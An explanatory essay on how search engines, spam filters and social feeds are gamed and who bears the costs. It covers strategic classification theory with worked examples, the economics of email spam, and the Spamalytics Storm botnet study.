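# Who else pays when ranking systems and those gaming them compete: search, email, social feeds and AI

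## Two sides competing, and the people in between

Search engines, spam filters and social media feeds sort material that strangers submit, and some of those strangers try to cheat the sorting. Websites have manipulated search rankings since the 1990s, spammers have worked around email filters for about as long, and some social media accounts now post only to collect clicks and replies. The companies change their systems in response, and the other side adapts. Each round leaves people on neither side worse off, including readers, senders of ordinary mail and small publishers. Some of their losses come from the contest and some from the platforms' own business decisions, such as how many advertisements to put above the results, and it is often hard to tell which.

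Someone who wants new headphones might type "best headphones" into Google. Many of the results are lists of recommended models with affiliate links, which earn the site a commission when a visitor clicks through or buys. Those visits depend on the page's position in the results, whether or not anyone at the site has tried the headphones. *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024), which tracked 7,392 queries of this kind for a year, points out that readers who trust their search engine also trust whatever it ranks highly. A site can therefore profit from a reputation it hasn't earned. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) contrasts outlets that test products, such as Consumer Reports, with the many "best-of" lists made up of sponsored content, affiliate links and generic reviews by bots or unqualified writers, and adds that Google often puts the less reliable lists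 first.

A reader who gives up on the lists might go to Amazon and sort Bluetooth headphones by average customer rating. When Which? (2022), the British consumer organisation, did this, it found only one established brand in the top ten, Bose, in eighth place. Reviews of toys, mugs and umbrellas had boosted some of the top-rated headphones. Amazon lets sellers merge the reviews of their own products, but some had found ways to merge in reviews from other people's listings, a trick sellers call review hijacking.

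Shopping is an unusually hard case because a high position there directly brings in money. A Google spokesperson objected to the Bevendorff study on the grounds that product reviews do not reflect the quality of search across billions of daily queries (Fortune, 2024).

### Why ranking invites gaming

A ranking system is software that decides what people see and in what order. A spam filter is a simple example with only two positions, the inbox and the junk folder. Operators of ranking systems care about things that software cannot measure directly, such as whether a reviewer tried the headphones or whether the recipient will welcome a message. They therefore rely on a proxy, a measurable substitute: links for quality, stars for satisfaction, clicks for interest. Optimizers are the people, firms and programs that change what they submit to do better under the ranking system. Because the system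 relies on a proxy, they can do this either by improving the thing itself or by improving only the proxy, which is usually easier. Google's *Why keeping spam out of Search is so important* similarly defines spam as techniques that mimic the signals of quality without delivering the quality.

The general principle is Goodhart's law, usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart's more technical 1975 version, quoted in *Embedded Agency* (2019), says that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later separated four mechanisms behind the law, two of which matter most for rankings. In the regressional kind, the proxy matches the goal imperfectly, so the top scorers are partly lucky even when nobody cheats. In the adversarial kind, as *The Problem with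 Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises it, adversaries game a proxy that someone else has chosen.

In a simple model, a ranking's highest-scoring items can be worse on average than items with lower scores. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) starts from the equation M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal, such as quality, M is the measure and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the discrepancy between them. A ranking picks the items with the highest M. If G and ξ are independent and both follow a bell curve with the same spread, an item that scores ten points above average is, on average, five points better than average, so picking by score still helps. But if the discrepancy has a thick tail, it occasionally takes enormous values. When that tail is a power law thicker than the goal's own, quality falls as the score rises among the very top items. The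 model treats the discrepancy as random, but optimizers create it deliberately. Gaming could plausibly produce a thick tail, because there is a limit to how good a headphone review can be, but a program can add thousands of links to it.

Operators can make their rankings harder to game by hiding the signals they use. In Google's *Another step to reward high-quality sites* (2012), the engineer Matt Cutts announced a change aimed at web spam but declined to name the signals behind it, to avoid giving people a way to game the results. Secrecy also hurts honest site owners, who have to guess which rule they broke when their traffic falls.

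When operators respond to gaming and optimizers adapt in turn, the contest becomes an arms race in which both sides spend more and neither stays ahead. Whether either side can stay ahead is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between systems. In product search, Bevendorff and colleagues found that Google's updates had a noticeable but mostly short-lived effect.

### Three contests

Early search engines matched words. In the standard formula, a word's contribution to a page's score is its share of the words on the page multiplied by its rarity across all pages. In an example from Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's *Web Spam Taxonomy*, "apple" appears six times in a text of 30 words, and in 4 documents out of 40, so it contributes 6/30 × 40/4 = 2. Adding the word six more times raises this to 12/36 × 40/4, or about 3.3, without improving the page. Site owners repeated words in this way,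 a practice called keyword stuffing, and some pasted a dictionary at the bottom of the page. In *The anatomy of a large-scale hypertextual Web search engine*, the 1998 paper that introduced Google, Brin and Page complained of "junk results" and of advertisers who set out to mislead keyword engines. Their solution was to count links, on the theory that people link to pages worth visiting.

The score they devised, PageRank, works like this:

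PR(A) = (1 − d)/N + d × [PR(T₁)/C(T₁) + … + PR(Tₖ)/C(Tₖ)]

Here T₁ to Tₖ are the pages that link to page A, C(T) is the number of links on page T, N is the number of pages on the web, and d is a constant, usually 0.85. A link from an important page counts for more, and a page with many links passes on less through each one. But the first term gives every page a small amount of rank, so a spammer can create ten thousand pages and point them all at one target to collect rank from each. Spammers built such networks of densely interlinked sites, known as link farms. *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998) had warned that any method that counts features people can copy is "prone to manipulation". It also described a personalized version, which gives this initial rank only to pages chosen to suit one user, as "virtually immune" to commercial interests, partly because buying links on important sites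 costs money. The web-wide score lacked this protection. Wu and Davison (2005), in *Identifying Link Farm Spam Pages*, ran 140 queries on Yahoo and found at least one link-farm page in the top ten for about 9 percent of them. Their countermeasure flagged a page if at least three of the domains it linked to also linked back, then flagged pages that linked to several flagged ones.

Google moved on to judging whole sites. Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) announced the update later called Panda, which lowered the rankings of sites that copied content or added little, and noticeably changed the results of 11.8 percent of queries. The 2012 change against keyword stuffing and link schemes affected about 3.1 percent of English queries and 5 percent of Polish ones, because spammers had targeted some languages more heavily than others. Spammers then began exploiting existing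 reputations instead of building fake ones. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) introduced policies against buying expired web addresses for the reputation they still had, mass-producing pages, and renting out space on a respected site. In May 2026 Google extended its spam policies to the AI-written answers in its results, according to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication for search marketers. By August Google had released three spam updates that year without stating what any of them targeted, and Schwartz's *November 2026 Google Webmaster Report* (2026) records another that began in September.

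Email went through a similar cycle. Early filters looked for words typical of spam, such as "Viagra", and spammers wrote "V1agra" or put the text inside an image. Filter designers then used statistical software that learned from sorted mail which words tend to appear in spam, and spammers padded their messages with ordinary text. Meanwhile, network operators began to judge the sender instead of the text, sharing blocklists of internet addresses that had sent spam before. Spammers responded with botnets, networks of ordinary people's computers hijacked with malicious software, so that mail arrived from thousands of addresses with no record of sending spam.

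Early social feeds had hardly any ranking. They showed the newest posts from the accounts a user followed first, and the obvious way to game that order was to post often. As the volume of posts grew, platforms began to order them by predicted engagement, the likelihood that a user would click, reply or keep watching. Twitter and Instagram both made the change in 2016. Engagement farming followed, in which people produce posts to collect clicks, replies or watch time, whatever the posts' worth to readers. Facebook responded in 2017 by pushing down posts that beg for votes, shares or tags. Google (2026) released an update in February 2026 to reduce sensational content and clickbait in Discover, its feed of suggested articles. Engagement farmers respond to such changes by shifting to whichever signals still raise a post's ranking.

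### How a bystander pays

A bystander is someone harmed by the contest who neither runs the ranking system nor tries to cheat it. Economists call harm to someone other than the party causing it an externality, as when factory smoke dirties the neighbours' washing. Either side can cause such harm. A spammer wastes readers' time, and a mail provider's filter can discard genuine email. The harm reaches bystanders by four routes.

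The most obvious harm is that bad material gets through. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina searched a major engine for "Kaiser pharmacy", and the second result was a page on techdictionary.com, a spam site with a few lines of useful text and thousands of pages built to boost other pages. The searcher loses a minute, but a person who falls for a fraudulent email can lose much more.

Defences cause a different kind of loss when they shut out honest parties. A job offer may land in the junk folder, or a website may drop in search results because it resembles spam. According to Google documentation described by PPC Land, a site penalised for breaking the spam policies may recover only after automated systems have observed its compliance for months. Unlike an inbox, a results page has a limited number of places near the top, so every bad page that gets through also pushes a good one down, even if no defence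 acted against the good one.

Everyone must also do extra work to be accepted. Website visitors solve puzzles to prove they are human, firms configure their mail servers to satisfy the big providers, and shop owners rewrite pages that their customers already understood. This work doesn't necessarily improve the message or the page, and it only gets honest people the treatment they would have received if nobody had cheated.

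The fourth route is the loss of a useful signal, which is easy to miss because no individual message or page has to be lost. Web pages can carry meta tags, hidden labels in which an author lists what the page is about. Spammers stuffed them so heavily that search engines gave them low priority or ignored them, and honest authors' accurate labels lost their use along with the false ones. Useful features can disappear in the same way. *The PageRank Citation Ranking* lists fast updating of documents among the features that search engines wanted to offer but found hard to provide because manipulators abused it. In the headphone case, a five-star average that a good manufacturer earned is now less informative to buyers.

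### Where the line blurs

Some people are clearly bystanders, such as the owner of a hijacked computer in a botnet or a blogger whose comment section fills with casino links. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina explain that spammers leave those links partly to raise their own pages in search rankings, so the blogger is harmed by a contest between spammers and search engines.

Honest websites are harder to assign to a side. Search engine optimization, or SEO, means changing pages, or the links to them, so that they rank higher, and it ranges from helpful to deceptive. Google approves of what it calls "white hat" SEO, such as making a site faster or using the words that ordinary people type instead of industry jargon. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina are stricter and count as spam anything done to raise a page's rank without improving its true value. By that test, most professional optimizers were spammers.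 Wu and Davison concluded that there is often "no clear boundary", since one search engine may permit what another forbids.

Google's *Do you need an SEO?* advises a small local business that it can probably do much of the work itself. It also warns that a consultant who creates deceptive content can get a client's site removed entirely from the index, and that the client remains responsible. If one of two bakeries on the same street hires a consultant, the other may slip down the results even though its bread and website are as good as before. If both hire one, they may end up where they started, each with a bill to pay. Each bakery is then an optimizer, because it changes what it submits, and also a bystander, because it is not trying to cheat anyone. A site can work on its ranking and still be a bystander as long as it does not use deception.

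HouseFresh, a small site that reviews air purifiers, both criticizes search rankings and competes in them. Its staff say they create content "by and for humans", and complain that many consistent winners in Google Search rely on brand popularity, volume of content and deceitful practices. But HouseFresh earns its living from affiliate commissions, as Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, observed. It therefore competes for the same positions and the same money as the sites it accuses. Search had not failed everyone, either. The Nieman Lab writer had bought air purifiers the year before on the advice of Wirecutter, an established product-testing site, which was also Google's first result for "best air purifier reviews".

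## Why a stricter filter can cost honest people more

A rule that keeps out cheats also makes honest people do extra work, and a stricter rule can demand more of it. Researchers study this extra work in strategic classification, the theory of what happens when people change how they look to get a better decision from a rule. "Classification" here means sorting people or things into accepted and rejected, as a spam filter does with mail and a bank does with loan applications.

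### The institution's rule and the public's response

In the standard model, an institution publishes a rule, f, that takes a person's features, x, such as a credit history, and returns 1 for acceptance or 0 for rejection. Each person can then change those features from x to some x′ at a cost of c(x, x′). Acceptance is worth 1, so the person ends up with f(x′) − c(x, x′). People who already pass change nothing, and neither do people for whom passing would cost more than 1. Everyone else makes the lowest-cost change that gets them accepted. Δ(x) stands for the features that a person who starts with x ends up presenting. The institution anticipates these responses when it chooses its rule. Game theorists call the outcome a Stackelberg equilibrium, the result of a game in which one side commits to a move and the other side responds.

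Early work on the model judged rules only by how well they served the institution. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, added the cost to the people under judgment. They compare two quantities:

Accuracy after gaming: U(f) = P[ f(Δ(x)) = y ]

Social burden: B(f) = E[ min c(x, x′) over all x′ with f(x′) = 1 | y = 1 ]

Here y is 1 for a person who deserves acceptance and 0 for one who does not. U is the share of people the rule sorts correctly after they have responded to it. B is the average, across deserving people, of the lowest cost each would have to bear to be accepted, which is zero for those who already pass.

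Their main theorem says that any rule that serves an institution better under gaming than the rule that was best without gaming also raises the social burden. The proof starts from ℓ(x), the chance that a person with features x deserves acceptance. It assumes that moving to features with a higher ℓ costs something, that a larger increase costs more, and that moving to a lower ℓ is free. Since people raise their ℓ only as far as they must, every rule works like a threshold at the lowest ℓ it accepts.

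Without gaming, the best threshold is 0.5, which accepts exactly those people who are more likely than not to deserve acceptance. Once gaming starts, some people below 0.5 raise their scores enough to pass. Lowering the threshold would let in more of them, so the institution can improve accuracy only by raising it. Accuracy rises until someone with an ℓ of exactly 0.5 is barely willing to make the effort to reach the threshold. Raising it further excludes people who probably deserve acceptance, so accuracy falls. But each increase also moves the threshold farther from everyone below it, including deserving people, who must then do more on average to be accepted.

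### A worked example

Suppose people's true quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and equals their chance of deserving acceptance. They can raise their apparent quality at a cost of 2 per unit, but their true quality never changes. Acceptance is worth 1, so nobody will raise their apparent quality by more than half a unit.

If nobody can game, a threshold of 0.5 sorts 75 percent of people correctly. When gaming becomes possible, even someone with a quality of 0 can reach 0.5. Everyone passes, and because only half of them deserve to, accuracy falls to 50 percent. To bring accuracy back to 75 percent, the institution has to raise the threshold to 1.0, which people with a quality below 0.5 cannot reach. It then accepts the same people it accepted before anyone gamed the rule.

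These people now bear a burden. In this example the social burden is (2/3)τ³ for a threshold τ, so doubling the threshold from 0.5 to 1 multiplies the burden by eight, from 0.083 to 0.667.

| Threshold | Accuracy | Social burden | Average spending per deserving person | Deserving people rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, gaming impossible | 0.75 | not applicable | 0 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0% |
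| 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.281 | 0.208 | 6% |
| 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 25% |

At the higher thresholds, the burden is larger than what deserving people actually spend, because it also includes what those who give up would have had to spend. A deserving person with a quality of 0.2 would need to spend 1.6 to reach 1.0 and won't do it, but the 1.6 still goes into the average. Milli and colleagues defined the burden this way so that it would not depend on guesses about how people behave. They add that the trade-off also holds for the average net benefit to deserving people. In the example, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1.0 cuts that benefit from 0.92 to 0.42.

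The definition can mislead, though. If a unit of apparent quality cost 10 instead of 2, a threshold of 0.6 would be enough to restore accuracy to 0.75, and deserving people would spend only 0.053 each on average. The social burden would still rise to 0.72, because it would include large sums that nobody would spend.

The middle threshold in the table is often the better choice. Moving from 0.5 to 0.75 recovers three quarters of the lost accuracy for about a third of the extra burden. Milli and colleagues recommend such compromises, for example in distributing aid after a natural disaster. People in need may find it very hard to change how they appear to the agency, but false claims tie up scarce supplies, so neither extreme makes sense.

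Gaming doesn't force an institution to use the strictest threshold. In this example, an institution that reacts to the applications it receives, without committing to a rule in advance, can settle at any threshold from 0.75 to 1.0. At 0.75, the people who have raised their scores to the threshold have an average true quality of 0.5, so the institution has no reason to reject them.

*Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) shows that a fixed threshold inevitably treats some similar people differently. With a threshold of 1.0, someone with a quality of 0.51 gets in at a cost of 0.98, while someone at 0.49 stays out because getting in would cost 1.02.

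### Groups that pay different prices

Some people can change their features more easily than others. Milli and colleagues mention social media companies that look for "influencers", where wealthy users can buy followers but everyone else has to earn them. Suppose the numerical example has a second group with the same spread of quality but a cost of 3 per unit instead of 2. Its burden is one and a half times the first group's at every threshold. The gap between the groups therefore also grows eightfold, from 0.042 at a threshold of 0.5 to 0.333 at 1.0.

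Even when meeting the standard is equally hard for everyone, a gap between groups can open if the deserving members of one group look worse on paper. Grammatical errors in a job application may suggest carelessness, but careful applicants who aren't native speakers make them too.

Milli and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, and records of whether each borrower fell at least 90 days behind on a debt over the next 18 to 24 months. Lenders typically required a score of 58 for their best rates, which corresponds to 620 on the usual scale of 300 to 850. Black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid, so more of them needed to gain many points to reach any given cutoff. Milli and colleagues then assumed that each extra point costs every borrower the same amount. As the cutoff rose, the gap widened between what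 Black and white borrowers who repaid would have to spend to reach it. The gap widened faster when the researchers raised the cost per point, and faster still when they assumed that Black borrowers pay more per point. That is plausible, since people on lower wages find it harder to pay down debt. The scores and repayment records are real, but the study assumed the cost of a point and did not measure what borrowers spent.

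A common test of fairness is whether a system accepts an equal share of the deserving people in each group. According to *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025), groups can still carry quite different burdens when a system passes this test.

Unequal prices also determine who the institution's mistakes hurt. Suppose the institution in the example wants everyone with a quality of 0.5 or more. People who pay 3 per unit can climb only a third of a unit, so a threshold of 1.0 wrongly rejects those between 0.5 and 0.67. A threshold of 0.83 would sort this group perfectly, but it would also let in people who pay less and have a quality as low as 0.33. Any sensible threshold lies between 0.83 and 1.0, and its mistakes always favour the people who pay less.

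Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, proved this for any single published rule that applies to both groups, including rules that combine several features whose manipulation costs rise linearly. Their motivating example is the SAT, the American college admissions test. Courses that teach test-taking tricks raise scores without making students better prepared, and access to these courses tends to vary with income and race.

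Hu and colleagues found that subsidizing the group that pays more can leave both groups worse off. In their example, half the candidates belong to an advantaged group and half to a disadvantaged one, with starting scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. Advantaged candidates are truly qualified if they start at 0.4 or above, and disadvantaged candidates if they start at 0.3 or above. Without a subsidy, the institution sets its threshold at 0.398, which sorts the disadvantaged group perfectly but wrongly admits advantaged candidates who start between 0.272 and 0.4.

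The institution then offers to pay about 44 percent of the disadvantaged group's costs. Because that group can now raise its scores further, the institution raises the threshold to 0.546. It no longer admits unqualified advantaged candidates, but it now rejects qualified disadvantaged ones who start between 0.3 and 0.348. Disadvantaged candidates who still get in spend more than they did without the subsidy. For one who starts at 0.35, spending rises from about 0.47 to about 0.99, after the subsidy. The institution benefits, but no candidate in either group does.

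Hu and colleagues proved that subsidies can backfire, not that they usually do. A subsidy backfires when the stricter threshold that follows harms candidates more than the subsidy helps them. An institution can prevent this by keeping its decisions the same after it introduces the subsidy. The researchers also found cases in which everyone, including the institution, would be better off if nobody could change their features.

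### Most people game imperfectly

In the worked example, a threshold of 1.0 is the most accurate choice only if everyone knows the rule and responds to it perfectly. If half the people never change anything, the best threshold is 0.75, with an accuracy of 0.69 and a burden of 0.281. If the institution still assumes everyone will game the rule and chooses 1.0, it rejects everyone who did nothing, deserving or not. Its accuracy falls to 0.625, and the burden more than doubles.

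Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, proved a general version of this. They considered every pattern of behaviour in which people never put more into being accepted than acceptance is worth to them, and in which lowering the threshold never causes anyone to be rejected. Among these patterns, under mild conditions, the standard assumption of perfect gaming leads the institution to set the highest threshold and therefore impose the highest burden. They also argue on moral grounds that an institution shouldn't plan around whichever plausible account of people's behaviour does the public the most harm.

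Researchers can also test the assumption that people game perfectly. If it holds, many people should score exactly at a cutoff and nobody just below it. Jagadeesan and colleagues found little sign of this. The distribution of American credit scores from 2003 is smooth around the 620 cutoff. Yelp, the restaurant review site, rounds its ratings to the nearest half star, so a restaurant just short of a rounding point has a reason to buy fake reviews. But the ratings show no significant jump at those points.

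New York's high school exit exams were an exception. Scores piled up just above the pass mark because the teachers grading the exams nudged students over it. After reforms in 2012 largely ended the practice, the pile disappeared. The teachers fit the standard model because they knew exactly where the pass mark was and controlled the score directly, while their students could only study harder or guess better.

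A smooth curve doesn't prove that nobody is gaming, because people may be trying and missing. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports such misses in an experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. A smartphone app recorded how participants used their phones and paid them if its formula classified them as, for example, having a high income. Participants who saw the formula tended to change their habits in the right direction, but by widely varying amounts. Those who did not see it often changed them in the wrong direction.

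In a user study reported in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) found that people tended to underrate the most important feature and overrate the least important one, and that these errors grew as the rule became more complex. As a result, some people spend effort and still fall short, while others spend effort when they would have passed anyway. Clumsy gaming does not always help the institution, which would do better with skilled gamers if many qualified people fall short while unqualified people overshoot.

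Jagadeesan and colleagues therefore proposed a model in which each person aims at a slightly wrong threshold. The model produces smooth curves like the real ones, and they proved that in a simple setting it leads to a lower burden than perfect gaming.

Imperfect gaming also affects whether a contest settles. Suppose an institution keeps refitting its rule to the latest data, and some people, however few, never game. Gamers jump to the threshold and leave a gap just below it that contains only people who never game, some of them deserving. Lowering the threshold therefore appears to have no downside. Once the institution lowers it, unqualified people game their way past the new threshold, and the institution raises it again. In simulations with 100,000 people, these swings were large even when very few people stayed honest, and much smaller when gamers aimed for the threshold imprecisely.

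Milli and colleagues had already called perfect responses unlikely, and suggested starting with the lenient threshold and raising it gradually as people learn to game the rule. Self-published romance novelists, for instance, traded tips in private chat groups on how to game Amazon's book recommendations. Imperfect responses change how strict a sensible institution should be, and so how large the burden is, but a higher threshold is still harder to reach however people behave.

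The link between accuracy and burden is weaker when a rule draws on many features. Milli and colleagues assume that how hard a change is depends only on how much it raises the chance of deserving acceptance. But a student can take a course to improve a test score and can't change last year's grades. An institution can therefore rely more on features that are hard to fake, instead of raising the bar for everyone.

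Björkegren and colleagues built a rule of this kind. They first paid participants to change particular habits, to find out which were easy to change. Sending more text messages was easy, for example, while receiving more was harder. When participants could see the formula, the accuracy of ordinary rules fell by 23 percent on average, while the new rule's accuracy fell by about 8 percent. In experiments on other data, *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) found that models of similar accuracy could impose very different burdens, and that the most accurate models consistently imposed smaller burdens than moderately accurate ones. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) describes a way to take the burden on the public into account while training a model.

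### When effort improves the thing itself

In the standard model every change is cosmetic, but the pressure of a rule can also make people better at what it is meant to measure. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, asked when a rule can bring this about. In their main example, a teacher grades students on a test and on homework. Students can study, which raises both marks. They can also cheat on the test or copy the homework, each of which raises only one mark. The teacher sees the marks and never the effort. Some way of weighting the two marks will make studying the best strategy if and only if

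(gain on the test from studying ÷ gain on the test from cheating) + (gain on homework from studying ÷ gain on homework from copying) ≥ 1

with every gain measured per hour of effort. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to each mark, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 3 points to one of them. To match an hour of study, a student would need two thirds of an hour of cheating and two thirds of an hour of copying, or 80 minutes in all. With the right weights studying wins, even though it is the slower way to raise either mark alone. If an hour of study added only 1 point to each mark, the dishonest route would take 40 minutes, and no weighting could make a student spend all their time studying.

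The same logic can help a platform. A restaurant can pay for good reviews or pay people to check in as customers on Yelp. Better food improves its reviews and brings in more check-ins, so a ranking that balances the two gives the owner more reason to improve the food.

Milli and colleagues accept that a higher burden on deserving people may be justified if the rule also leads others to improve. How often it does depends on the costs of improving and gaming. In a one-off test, nobody improves if gaming costs less. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) studies people who face a series of promotions and demotions. They never choose to improve if (1 − βγ)c⁺ > c⁻, where c⁺ is the cost of a unit of improvement and c⁻ the cost of a unit of gaming. The factors β and γ lie between 0 and 1, and together they reflect how much people care about later rounds and how much of an improvement lasts.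 If improving costs 3, gaming costs 2 and βγ is 0.5, the long-run cost of improving is 1.5, which is less than the cost of gaming, so a well-designed series of levels may be able to reward improvement.

In the model in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), people close to the cutoff always prefer an easy trick that might fail to a harder improvement that is certain to work.

Kleinberg and Raghavan argue that hiding the rule is a poor substitute for designing it well. People can learn about the rule from its decisions, and secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works.

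### Mail, search and feeds

A spam filter comes closest to the model, because it makes a yes-or-no decision and senders can adjust their messages until they pass. Means-tested welfare is also similar. Björkegren and colleagues cite evidence that after a census began asking about flat-screen televisions, people underreported owning one by 16 percent in a follow-up survey. They also cite a Colombian programme in which local officials learned the eligibility formula, and the manipulation that followed amounted to 7 percent of the national health and social security budget.

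Search fits less well because pages compete for a limited number of places near the top. *Strategic ranking*, a paper about settings such as college admissions, models this by making each applicant's reward depend on their rank after everyone has made an effort. The bar can then rise because competitors put in more effort, even if the operator never changes the rule, as happened with the two bakeries that both hired consultants. The paper also finds that some randomness in the rewards can reduce the disadvantage of applicants with fewer resources.

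Social feeds usually have no single cutoff, since a little more engagement can bring a little more reach. Jagadeesan and colleagues attribute the pile-ups in the standard model to all-or-nothing decisions, so there is less reason to expect them in a feed.

The model also assumes a public rule, but operators of search engines and feeds hide much of what they measure. It is unclear how many of them plan for gaming as the theory describes. In 2021 *Strategic Classification Made Practical* reported that algorithms from this field were not in widespread use, mainly because the work was so theoretical.

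A bank eventually learns which borrowers repaid, but Björkegren and colleagues point out that search engines, social media and spam filters have no such definite record to learn from. Without an agreed list of the pages that deserve to rank first, nobody can calculate the social burden of a change to Google's results the way Milli and colleagues modelled it for credit scores.

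## What email spam costs the people who receive it

In *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated that email spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide. Spam therefore cost others about $100 for each dollar gained by those responsible, a measure Rao and Reiley call the externality ratio. These estimates were published in 2012 and don't measure the cost of spam today.

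### Five seconds at a time

Most of the $20 billion is time that people spend deleting messages. Stop Junk Mail (2012), a British site that campaigns against unwanted advertising, reconstructed the sum:

90 billion spam messages a day × 1.2 percent that reach an inbox = 1.08 billion a day

1.08 billion × 365 days × 5 seconds = 547.5 million hours a year

547.5 million hours × $25 an hour = $13.7 billion a year

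Filtering software, the staff who install and maintain it, and the extra servers that spam requires cost another $6.5 billion, bringing the total to $20.2 billion.

The total depends on how many spam messages people see. Rao and Reiley called the 1.2 percent an educated guess, and they used a higher share for a typical spam campaign. According to *The economics of spam*, a blog post from the textbook publisher Pearson, 1.8 percent of that campaign's messages reach an inbox. At that rate, the lost time would cost $20.5 billion a year instead of $13.7 billion.

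Five seconds spent on a spam message is worth about 3.5 cents at $25 an hour. Stop Junk Mail spreads the messages across 243.5 million American internet users, which comes to 4.4 messages, 22 seconds and 15 cents per person per day. Few people would change their email provider over 15 cents a day, let alone write to a politician.

### Why so little money keeps spam going

An advertiser breaks even when the share of messages that lead to a sale, multiplied by the profit on each sale, equals the cost of sending one message. The journal article compares several kinds of advertising for a product that earns $50 a sale, in a passage quoted in the MetaFilter forum discussion *The Economics of Spam* (2013). The last column can be calculated from the other figures.

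| Kind of advertising | Sales needed per 100,000 messages | Implied cost per million messages |
|---|---|---|
| Direct mail on paper | 2,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Premium online display | 10 | $5,000 |
| Standard online display | 2 | $1,000 |
| Spam at retail prices | 0.2 | $100 |
| Spam from a rented botnet | 0.06 | $30 |

Based on Rao and Reiley's published figures, every million spam messages cost recipients about $417 in time and defenders another $198, none of which the spammer pays. A spammer who rents a botnet needs only one buyer in about 1.7 million messages to break even, so they gain nothing by leaving anyone out, unlike someone who pays a dollar to mail each leaflet. If spammers had to pay $417 per million messages, the cost of recipients' time alone, instead of the $30 they pay now, they would need about fourteen times as many buyers to break even.

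### Twenty-eight sales

In *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues tried to measure how often spam leads to a sale, because they knew of no well-documented figure. Joshua Corman of IBM had claimed that Storm, a large botnet, was earning "millions and millions of dollars every day".

Sending spam themselves would have raised legal and ethical problems, so the researchers diverted spam that Storm was already sending. Storm's master servers sent orders through infected machines called proxies to worker machines, which sent the mail. The researchers infected eight of their own virtual machines, which Storm then used as proxies. As the orders passed through, the researchers' software replaced the links in the messages with links to a copy of the advertised pharmacy site. Recipients got spam they would have got anyway, but those who clicked reached a harmless page. Visitors could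 fill a shopping basket, but clicking "Checkout" returned an error. The researchers counted each such click as a sale, though they could not tell whether the visitor would have paid.

Over 26 days in March and April 2008, these proxies relayed instructions to Storm's workers to send 347.6 million pharmacy messages. Mail servers accepted about 82.7 million and rejected the rest because the address was invalid or the sending machine was on a blocklist. The messages drew 10,522 visitors to the site, and 28 of them tried to buy products worth a total of $2,731.88. All but one of the 28 wanted male-enhancement products.

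The pharmacy campaign made one sale per 12.4 million messages, far too few to break even on a rented botnet. The advertised pharmacies typically paid about half the price of a sale to whoever brought in the customer, so the sender would have received about $1,366. Sending the messages would have cost more than $25,000 at the retail rate of just under $80 per million. Kanich and colleagues inferred that Storm's operators were probably sending the pharmacy spam on their own account, and that their main expense was therefore the labour of perhaps two or three good programmers. As evidence, they cited the nearly identical mixes of addresses used in the pharmacy campaign and the campaigns that spread Storm itself.

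The researchers estimated that they had intercepted about 1.5 percent of Storm's activity. On that basis, the full pharmacy campaign would have earned about $7,000 a day, or on the order of $3.5 million a year, before the pharmacies took their share. They called it dangerous to extrapolate from 28 sales and strongly warned other researchers against using their rates to justify assumptions in other contexts.

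In Rao and Reiley's account of a typical campaign, as Pearson summarises it, a spammer sends 8.3 million messages, about 150,000 reach an inbox, 375 of those lead to a click, and one click leads to a $50 sale. The Storm experiment also produced almost exactly 375 visits per sale. Rao and Reiley's figures imply earnings of $6 per million messages, and spreading $200 million over a year's worldwide spam also gives about $6. This agreement is weaker evidence if both results depend on the same 28 sales from the Storm experiment.

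Six dollars per million emails would not cover the cost of sending them. *All the Spammers in the World May Only Make $200 Million*, an extract from an Atlantic article posted on dotat.at, quotes Rao and Reiley's price of $20 to $50 per million. Either most spam sold better than Storm's, or much of it came from people who owned their botnets and paid no rent.

### How far the total moves

The cost of time is the product of four inputs (volume, inbox share, seconds and wage), so halving any one of them halves that cost. The table shows how the total and the ratio change when one input changes and the rest stay as published.

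| Change | Yearly cost | Externality ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | $20.2 billion | 101 |
| Volume, inbox share, seconds or wage halved | $13.3 billion | 67 |
| Volume, inbox share, seconds or wage doubled | $33.9 billion | 169 |
| 1 second per message | $9.2 billion | 46 |
| 16 seconds per message | $50.3 billion | 252 |
| Defence spending halved | $16.9 billion | 85 |
| Defence spending doubled | $26.7 billion | 133 |
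| Spammers' revenue of $300 million | $20.2 billion | 67 |
| All five cost inputs halved at once | $4.1 billion | 21 |

The time per message matters most, because published values differ so widely. The economist Joshua Gans asked a few people and concluded in Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012) that dealing with a spam message takes about one second. Nucleus Research reported in *Spam the repeat offender* that in March 2007 the average user spent 16 seconds reviewing and deleting each one, down from 30 seconds in 2004. These users also found 21 spam messages a day in their inboxes, nearly five times the 4.4 in Stop Junk Mail's calculation. One second seems reasonable for an obvious pill advertisement, but a convincing fake invoice could easily take longer than 16.

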